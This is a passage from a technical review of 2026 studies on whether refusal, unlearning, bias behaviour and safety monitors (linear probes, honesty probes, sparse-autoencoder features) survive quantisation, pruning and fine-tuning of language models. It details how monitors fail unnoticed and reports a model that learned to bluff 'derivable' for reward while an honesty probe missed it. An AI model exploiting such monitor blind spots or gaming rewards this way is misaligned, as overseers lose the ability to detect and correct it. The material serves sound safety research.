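Safety training also teaches models not to guess about people. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested this with 12,148 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical question describes two people and asks which did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown". The researchers put every question five times to three models at five levels of precision.

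Across the three models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 per cent at 16 bits to 24.2 per cent at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 per cent. Rath and Maliakkal also tracked the questions to which a model had never given a stereotyped answer at 16 bits. The table shows the percentage of these questions to which the model gave at least one stereotyped answer after quantisation, and the rise in perplexity.

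| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Quantisation does little damage to refusal down to 6 bits, but the damage grows sharply between 4 and 3 bits. Parameter count doesn't explain which models are most affected, since the damage was about three times as large in Mistral as in Qwen, which is nearly the same size.

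These percentages exaggerate the move towards stereotypes, because a question that started with no stereotyped answers could only get worse. On questions that had always drawn a stereotyped answer, the rate fell from 95.8 to 70.6 per cent, so rounding disrupted the models' answers in both directions. The overall rise of 6.7 points is the better estimate of the net effect, and it fits with models becoming less likely to answer "unknown". Answers that the software failed to read could also affect the 3-bit figures, but Rath and Maliakkal don't report how many there were at each precision.

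### Unlearned content that comes back

Developers sometimes train a model to forget material such as private data, copyrighted books or dangerous technical knowledge. Quantisation can undo this "unlearning". *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning usually changes many weights by tiny amounts, often less than one rounding step at 4 bits. Suppose the steps are 0.05 wide and unlearning moves a weight from 0.137 to 0.130. Both values round to 0.15, so the quantised model gets the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

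Wee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhiwei Zhang and others in which quantised models recovered up to 83 per cent of the information they had been trained to forget. *QUAIL* (2026) also found recovery above 80 per cent in some settings. An evaluator who tests only the 16-bit model would miss this, and someone who quantises the model just to make the file smaller could restore the information unintentionally.

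Most proposed fixes make the unlearning changes large enough to survive rounding. Unlearning through LoRA does this by concentrating the change rather than spreading it thinly. QUAIL penalises the model during unlearning unless its outputs move a minimum distance from their old values. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights at which small errors don't bring the knowledge back, perturbing only about 0.1 per cent of the parameters to find them.

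Unlearning methods help, but their effects don't always fully survive quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten material at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of general usefulness at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, at 4 bits, the score for remembered facts rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books.

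By the same logic, quantisation might restore refusal in an abliterated model, because abliteration is also a precise edit to the weights. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that this is why quantisation partly restored danger signals in the internal states of an abliterated Qwen3 4B. However, the model still refused nothing at 4 bits, and its harmful answers fell only from 90.4 to 87.5 per cent.

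### Quantisation methods designed to preserve alignment

Wee and colleagues tried to protect safety during quantisation itself. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, compares the quantised model with two others: the chat model, which has had safety training, and the base model from which the developer made it. It adjusts how the weights and internal states are scaled and rotated before rounding, so as to minimise

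*loss = distance from chat model − α × distance from base model*

The distances measure how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The first covers the tokens that are most likely under the chat model. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models, because the later training affected these most. Wee and colleagues set *α* to 0.75. Without this selection of tokens, a weight of 1 made the model's perplexity rise drastically.

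The tests of the method used 4 bits for both weights and internal states, which is much harsher than the formats most people run. The table shows percentage accuracy on SafetyBench.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chat model | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Plain rounding | 37.5 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Best competing method | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| Contrastive method | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

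The method recovered about half of the remaining loss in Llama 3.1 8B, but almost none in Qwen2 7B. It took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for the method it builds on. It needs no safety data, but it requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

SafetyBench tests whether a model can identify safe answers, but a model that can do this may still carry out a harmful request. Wee and colleagues measured attack success directly for only one model, Qwen2 7B, where their method also did best. They describe an earlier method, Q-resafe, which repairs a model after quantisation and requires additional curated data. Tan and colleagues measured harmful compliance for Q-realign, but neither their main results nor those of the contrastive method cover an ordinary chat model in a 4-bit GGUF file.

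## Can a probe fitted on the original model monitor its modified copies?

In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction hardly changed even in quantised copies that refused far fewer requests. A probe fitted on the original model might therefore still detect harmful requests that a modified copy no longer refuses. Reusing it would save an operator a lot of work, because a new probe needs labelled requests and testing.

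### How a threshold can fail while the ranking survives

To fit a probe, a researcher runs several hundred labelled requests through the original model and records the internal state *h* for each, at one layer and one token position. The researcher then fits *w* and *b*, usually by logistic regression, to make the score *w·h + b* high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The default threshold is zero, where the probe's estimated probability of harm is one half.

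Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it stays the same wherever the operator puts the threshold.

Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average in the original model and harmful ones score 6. The scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is halfway, at 3. Fine-tuning then lowers the harmful average to 3.3 and leaves the harmless scores unchanged.

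| Model | Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.000 |
| Copy | 3 | 38% | 0.1% | 0.990 |
| Copy | 2.33 | 17% | 1% | 0.990 |
| Copy | 1.65 | 5% | 5% | 0.990 |

The probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, but the old threshold misses more than a third of the harmful requests. An operator who tracked only the false alarm rate wouldn't notice, because it hasn't changed. A lower threshold catches most of the missed requests but causes more false alarms, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests now overlap more.

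AUROC changes so little here because it is already close to its maximum. A more sensitive measure is the separation *d′*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which fell from 6 to 3.3. For bell curves of equal width,

*AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

### Refusal in 138 fine-tuned copies

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes on 138 copies of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 120 of the copies by fine-tuning each model with LoRA on each of five harmless datasets, using three random seeds. They made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three of the datasets. Every run used 1,600 examples.

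The Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca datasets contain general instructions, with Code-Alpaca covering programming. GSM8K contains only school mathematics, and MedQA contains only medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Original | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
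| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not tested |

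Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 copies. Alpaca weakened refusal in every copy trained on it. GSM8K was the only task data that weakened refusal, and it did so only in OLMo 2 13B. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri had found much more damage when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics problems, with harmful compliance of 34 per cent, so task data isn't safe in general. Different harmful requests and training settings may explain the gap between the two studies.

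Harmful compliance rates also varied with the random seed. Copies that differed only in their seed were up to 26 percentage points apart, although the median difference was 5. Three copies of Qwen3 14B trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 10.1, 13.2 and 35.8 per cent of harmful requests. Testing one copy therefore doesn't show how safe the next will be, even if both are trained the same way.

### Reading the request or the start of the answer

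In a chat model's input, a few template tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the model's turn. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on each original model at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. They then applied the probes unchanged to every copy. The table summarises the results, with the separation *d′* as a share of its value in the original model.

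| Measure | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any copy | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, copies with weakened refusal | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Median separation kept, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median separation kept, refusal not weakened | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Median separation with a newly fitted probe, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.67 |

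At the request's last token, the old probe worked as well on the copies as on the originals. This was true even for the Ministral copy that carried out 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. The internal states at this token had moved in the copies, and in those with weakened refusal they had moved by about half the distance between the original model's harmful and harmless averages. But only movement along the probe's weights *w* changes its output, and since the probe still worked, most of the movement must have been in other directions.

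At the template's last token, the scores of harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. In the copies with weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups' average scores fell by about half, and the scores became more spread out. No harmless request crossed the old threshold in any copy, so tracking false alarms would not have revealed the drift.

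The model's state at the template's last token seems to reflect what the model is about to do. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In the copies with weakened refusal, the median score at the template's last token was 0.62 for requests the model refused and 0.39 for those it carried out. At the request's last token, the requests it carried out still scored 0.95. This supports the view that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal without removing the model's ability to recognise harm.

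Some of the drift is unrelated to harm, because fine-tuning disturbs activations at the template's last token in general. A control probe for request length also lost separation there, keeping 0.72 of its separation in copies where refusal had held and 0.58 in copies where it had weakened. However, the harmfulness probe's losses followed the loss of refusal much more closely.

That link gives operators a quick test of a copy's refusal. They can run labelled requests through the copy and measure how much separation the old probe has lost at the template's last token, without generating or judging any answers. Within a single family, this loss ranked copies fairly well by how much their refusal had weakened, with absolute correlations between 0.69 and 0.93. The amount of loss can't be compared across models. Some Gemma copies kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of their separation although their compliance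 rose by at most 8 points, while copies of Qwen3 32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 although their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points.

### Requests from unfamiliar sources

The near-perfect scores at the request's last token depend partly on the test data. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from two safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca and Dolly, so a probe could partly learn to tell the sources apart. They therefore also tested the probes on requests from other benchmarks. Even on the original models, AUROC at the same token was only 0.83 to 0.96 with ordinary harmless requests, and 0.67 to 0.93 with harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, which are written to sound harmful.

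The old threshold also worked badly on these requests, before any fine-tuning:

| Requests flagged in the original models | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from new sources | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 1–6% | 47–83% |

An operator therefore has to choose between two flawed positions for the probe. At the request's last token, the probe survives fine-tuning but misses between 49 and 73 per cent of the unfamiliar harmful requests at the old threshold. At the template's last token, it catches nearly all of them but produces many false alarms and becomes unreliable after fine-tuning. Setting a new threshold on varied requests should help at either position. On the new sources, the copies with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token, compared with 0.46 at the template's.

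### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested a larger change than a short LoRA run. Tsatsos fitted a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models, then applied it to two models derived from that base. The first was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the second was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. DeepSeek's distilled models started from the base models' weights, so the original probes still worked on their internal states. A student model with a different architecture would need a new probe.

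The probes were fitted on prompts from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. The table shows AUROC on prompt types left out of the probe's training data, and how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated.

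| Base model | Base | Distilled | Instruction-tuned | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

A rotation of 30 degrees weakens a probe only slightly. If rotation were the only change and the two groups were round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep 87 per cent of the separation between them, which is the cosine of the angle. An AUROC of 0.92 would then fall to about 0.89. The probes did slightly better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so an operator should test the old probe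 on the successor instead of comparing directions.

The probes also ranked an independent set of prompts from OR-Bench about as well on the modified models as on the base models, with AUROC changing by between −0.015 and +0.053. But they were much weaker on this set, even on the base models. Their AUROC there was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text. Of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models at the default threshold.

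A probe threshold chosen on one dataset also failed on another. Tsatsos set it to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This happened even on the base models, so an operator needs to recalibrate a probe when users' requests change as well as when the model does.

### Smaller models and other kinds of monitor

Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that frozen probes did noticeably worse. Duan fitted probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal data, detecting high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan tested the probes for each task at six layers, with five random subsamples of the training data, on up to twelve modified versions of each model, for a total of 2,520 cases.

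| Modification | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and internal states | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation alone did almost no harm to the probes, which is encouraging for people who run compressed models, but Duan tested none of the GGUF formats most common on exposed servers. Smaller numerical differences matter even less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the batch size and numerical precision used to run a model, and probe accuracy at the prompt changed by less than half a point. During generation, these differences sometimes changed which token the model produced, and the probe's classifications changed almost only in those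 cases.

Much of the apparent inconsistency between Duan's fine-tuning results and those of Cao and colleagues probably comes from the token position used for the probes. Duan used the final token of the chat-formatted prompt, which corresponds to the less stable of Cao and colleagues' two positions. Duan's test data were also harder. Even on the original models, the harmfulness probes had a median AUROC of 0.946.

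How often probes degraded also depended on what they detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases for probes detecting personal data, 36 per cent for harmfulness and 21 per cent for high stakes, but only 8 per cent for probes distinguishing unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to rewrite text without personal data, which may have disturbed the signal that the personal-data probe read. An operator therefore can't assume that a personal-data probe still works because a harmfulness probe does.

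In all these studies, competent researchers made the copies or used ones from large developers. Cao and colleagues used clean public datasets and standard settings, and Duan's LoRA adapters were also conventional. The results don't cover copies trained on mislabelled data or with a learning rate set far too high, or models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Recalibrating, realigning or refitting

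The easiest repair is to set a new threshold. An operator can run ordinary requests through the modified copy and choose the score that only 1 per cent of them exceed, as in the third row of the earlier example. This requires no harmful requests, but if real users send harmless requests that sound harmful, the sample should include some. Checking how many harmful requests the new threshold catches still requires some labelled examples.

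A new threshold can't restore lost separation. Duan measured how many harmful requests the harmfulness probe caught with false alarms fixed at 5 per cent, and this share fell by a median of 8.7 percentage points across all modifications. Duan's repair, realignment, also corrects the direction. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the copy, and fits a table of numbers *A* that converts the copy's internal states into approximations of the original's. The old probe then reads the converted state:

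*score = w·(Ah) + b*

In a trial of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical result was much better. The harmfulness probe's AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 on the original models. Duan also fitted new probes on some of the copies, and these recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss. Realignment therefore saves labelling rather than improving accuracy, and it requires access to the exact original model.

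A probe can also be designed from the start to work across models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each request by how close the model's internal state is to its states on several hundred fixed example requests. A new model only has to process those examples once, without labels. These probes held up better than ordinary ones after model updates and could also be moved between unrelated models. They were less accurate on a different model, with AUROC on the BeaverTails safety dataset falling from 0.949 to 0.864.

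### Deception and honesty probes

An honesty probe has to detect when a model gives an answer it has reason to know is false, which is different from detecting a harmful request. The closest test of reusing such a probe is in *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. Under some reward settings, the model learned to bluff by answering "derivable" to nearly every problem.

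Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe that read the correct answer from the model's internal state. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. It still ranked the problems well, with AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but at the old threshold it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable problems as derivable. An auditor comparing the probe's output with the model's answer would have found that they agreed and missed most of the bluffing.

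The average scores show that a new threshold could have corrected many of the errors. In these ten models, underivable problems averaged between 2 and 13, above the old threshold of 0 but below the derivable problems, which averaged between 22 and 27. In the models that stayed honest, the underivable averages remained well below 0, and the old threshold classified at least 91 per cent of all problems correctly.

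Deception probes can also fail in a way that no threshold can fix. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers often fit these probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these examples, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the probe may learn to detect either truth or what the task requires. If the task later calls for a false answer, a probe that detects the required answer will rank true and false answers in reverse. Researchers can't tell from the fitting data which one the probe learned.

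An honesty probe can be refitted on a weaker model, but how well it works seems to depend on the model's quality. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on up to about 153,000 labelled transcripts and found that they worked better on larger models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted honesty probes on five models after training them to give wrong answers. When the probes were tested on a different question set from the one they were fitted on, AUROC stayed above 0.99 in four models, including Gemma 2 2B, but fell to 0.91 in Pythia 1.4B. Pythia is the smallest and oldest of the five, so its size may not be the cause. The probes may also have detected traces of the fine-tuning rather than dishonesty.

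No published test appears to have applied a deception probe fitted on a 16-bit original to a 4-bit copy. Duan's results suggest that rounding alone would do little damage, but none of the four monitors in those tests was for deception.

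## Do feature dictionaries and circuits still describe a modified model?

A probe detects one property chosen in advance, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder should also cover properties that nobody thought to look for. Building this dictionary of features takes far more work than training a probe. The autoencoder is trained on millions or billions of tokens, and researchers then label thousands of features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most. Someone who runs a modified copy of the model would therefore like to reuse both the dictionary and its labels.

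### Training a dictionary and measuring its fit

The encoder turns the internal state *h* into a much longer list of feature activations, *z*, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state from that list:

*z = σ(W₁h + b₁)*

*ĥ = W₂z + b₂*

The function *σ* sets negative values to zero. In some versions it keeps only the largest few, such as the top 64. Each column of *W₂* is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt state. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

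*loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · sum of the activations in z*

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state, and the second is a penalty for using many features. Researchers usually report the fit as the fraction of variance unexplained:

*unexplained variance = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average state over the test text. A score of 0 means the dictionary rebuilds the states perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than always guessing the average. When researchers test the dictionary on a modified copy, *h* is the copy's state, so the score measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the copy's states and doesn't take the original model's features into account.

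### Dictionaries on pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google DeepMind's published dictionaries to pruned copies of two Gemma models. They used two pruning methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

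| Model and method | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda | 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Wanda | 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude | 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Wanda | 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
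| Wanda | 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries. The perplexity figures for Gemma 3 1B undermine that advice. The dictionary still fits a pruned copy with a perplexity of 34,020, but that copy no longer works, since it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 34,020 tokens. With 30 per cent of the weights removed, the dictionary fits the Wanda copy better, but the magnitude-pruned copy has lower perplexity. The Gemma 2 2B copy with 30 per cent removed by Wanda is a better example of successful reuse, although the unpruned model had an oddly high perplexity in this set-up.

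The very low scores for Gemma 3 may come from a few components of the internal state that are much larger than the rest. These would dominate both sums in the formula, so a dictionary could score well by capturing them and little else. When the same researchers rescaled the components to an equal spread and trained their own dictionaries, the dictionaries left 0.367 of the variance in the unpruned model unexplained. They trained on only 1.5 million tokens, which probably accounts for part of that figure.

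In an earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested what people can do with a reused dictionary as well as how well it fits. They removed half of Gemma 2 2B's weights with Wanda, then compared three dictionaries on the pruned model: the original, a new one trained on that model, and the original with a quarter of its own weights removed. One of their tests, RAVEL, edits features to change a single fact, such as which country a city is in, and checks that related facts stay the same. The table gives the average RAVEL score over six kinds of fact, where higher is better, for both the running internal state and the output of a layer's MLP (its block of neurons).

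| Dictionary | Unexplained, running state | RAVEL, running state | Unexplained, MLP | RAVEL, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Original, a quarter removed | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Newly trained | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The new dictionary fitted the pruned model better than the original did in both places, but it scored worse on RAVEL, and much worse for the MLP. A better fit therefore doesn't guarantee that editing a feature will have the intended effect. Gupte and colleagues tested both dictionaries only on the pruned model, so their results don't show how much pruning reduced the original dictionary's performance.

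### Dictionaries on quantised models

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* tested published dictionaries on Gemma 3 4B and 12B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The variance the dictionaries left unexplained hardly changed between 16 and 4 bits, rising from 0.0035 to 0.0038 in the smaller model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 in the larger. Rounding changed the internal states by 1.1 to 1.9 times the dictionary's own error, which was enough for a worse fit to show. The test did not compare the features themselves.

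In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through an original model and its rounded copies, applied one unchanged dictionary to all of them, and correlated each feature's activations in each copy with those in the original. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits | Gemma 2 2B, features surviving | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity | Pythia 70M, features surviving | Pythia 70M, perplexity |
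|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | +2.6% | 98% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81% | −5.6% | 86% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51% | +4.0% | 62% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 28% | +17.7% | 38% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12% | +46.1% | 15% | +371.1% |

At 6 bits, Gemma's other features were degraded but not lost, as none had a correlation below 0.5, whereas at 4 bits 55 per cent did. Duan ranked Gemma's features by their highest activation in the original model and found that 92 per cent of the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with only 5 per cent of the bottom quarter. Before quantising a model, someone who relies on a particular feature can therefore use its highest activation to estimate how likely it is to survive.

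The 4-bit results probably overstate the damage to the model files most people run. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for a whole row of weights, whereas common formats give each small block its own scale. The 4-bit copies in Rath and Maliakkal's bias tests had perplexity only 3 to 11 per cent above the original's. The apparent improvement at 7 bits is also weak evidence, because Gemma started with a perplexity of 459, or 46 with a longer context, and both are high for this model.

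### How the fit can stay good while the features change

Suppose *h* has two numbers, and the dictionary has feature A, with direction (1, 0), and feature B, with direction (0.8, 0.6). The encoder keeps only the feature that matches the state best. In the original model, a prompt produces the state (5, 0.5), which matches A with a strength of 5 and B with 4.3. The decoder uses A to rebuild the state as (5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. In the copy, the same prompt produces (4, 2.5), which matches A with 4 and B with 4.7. The decoder uses B to rebuild this state as (3.76, 2.82), with a squared error of 0.16.

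The fit has improved slightly, but feature B is now active instead of feature A. If A's label was "asks for a password" and B's was "mentions a login page", an auditor reading the labels would describe the prompt differently, and an alarm attached to A would not go off.

### Dictionaries on fine-tuned models

Most evidence on fine-tuned models comes from applying a dictionary trained on a base model to the developer's chat version of that model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the published Gemma 2 dictionaries, found that replacing the chat model's states with ones rebuilt by the base dictionary hurt text prediction only slightly more than using a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Its explanation was that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate and adds a few new ones. *Llama Scope* (2024) found that rebuilt states did even less harm in the chat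 version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base model, but warns that this may only mean the chat model's tasks tolerate errors better. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of Dream 7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found that the base dictionary transferred well at all but the deepest layer tested.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) checked both how well feature dictionaries fit and which features were active. They trained the dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. The dictionaries fit the chat models on chat conversations 7 to 8 per cent worse than they fit the base models on ordinary text. Most of that loss came from switching the text, and only 2 to 3 per cent from switching the model.

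However, the base and chat models' internal states differed substantially on 13 to 17 per cent of tokens. At those tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent of the active features were the same in both models. The dictionary still rebuilt the chat model's states fairly well, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large as the difference between the two models. The dictionary's directions were still useful, but they were active in different contexts in the chat model.

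To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. Part of the difference may come from the prompt format, since the two models had different tokens at the position the researchers read. Even so, an auditor who used the base model's 64 features to monitor the chat model would be watching mostly the wrong ones.

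Ordinary modified copies usually start from a chat model, so their features may change less than this. None of these studies tested copies trained on mislabelled data or with a badly chosen learning rate.

### What LoRA adds

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked only at the part of the internal state that fine-tuning changes. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA, at four ranks from 4 to 32, and computed the difference

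*d = h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original*

The published dictionary rebuilt *d* with an error 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of *d*, depending on the layer and rank, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. New dictionaries trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that tools built for the original model may not detect what LoRA adds.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published dictionary was trained to rebuild whole states, so a difference between two states is an unfamiliar input. A fairer test would rebuild each model's full state and check whether the difference between the two rebuilt states matches *d*. The fine-tuned models also gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so the test couldn't show whether a dictionary would miss a change in behaviour.

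The study also compared the new dictionaries' directions with the old ones. A typical new feature had a similarity of 0.066 with its closest match, which the paper describes as slightly above the chance value of about zero. But each match is the best of 16,384 candidates. With random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best match would typically have a similarity of about

*√(2 ln 16,384) / √3,584 ≈ 0.07*

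The new features therefore match the old ones no better than random directions would. They may be new concepts, or training may have barely moved them from their random starting points. Dictionaries trained on the same model often differ too. When Borobia and colleagues trained several on each model with different random seeds, only 1 to 4 per cent of features had a close match in another dictionary. Without comparing dictionaries from the same model, we can't tell whether LoRA caused a mismatch.

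### Testing what a feature does

Researchers have to change a feature and watch the model's behaviour to find out whether it still has the same effect. To test this for refusal, Galichin and colleagues combined the 64 features from the chat model into one direction and deleted it while the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell from 100 to about 10 per cent, the same result as deleting the refusal direction itself. Deleting a direction built from the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70 per cent. Adding the chat model's direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction almost never caused a refusal. The researchers could therefore still use the old dictionary to control the chat model, but only after selecting the features again.

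Borobia and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effect was about the same whether or not the feature had survived pruning, with at most a 1.2 per cent difference between the two groups. They infer that survival doesn't predict causal importance. But they compared the original model's predictions with those from a rebuilt state that lacked the feature. Rebuilding a state changes the predictions even when no feature is missing, and this error, present in both groups, may have masked the effect of any single feature. Comparing predictions from two rebuilt states, one with the feature and one without, would have avoided the problem.

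*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise assesses a feature's meaning, its role in the model's computation and its practical use separately. For a modified copy, someone could check that the feature activates on the same texts as before, read the texts that activate it most in the copy, and then change the feature by the same amount in both models and compare their answers. These checks are manageable for ten features that an operator relies on, but not for a whole dictionary.

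### Circuits after fine-tuning

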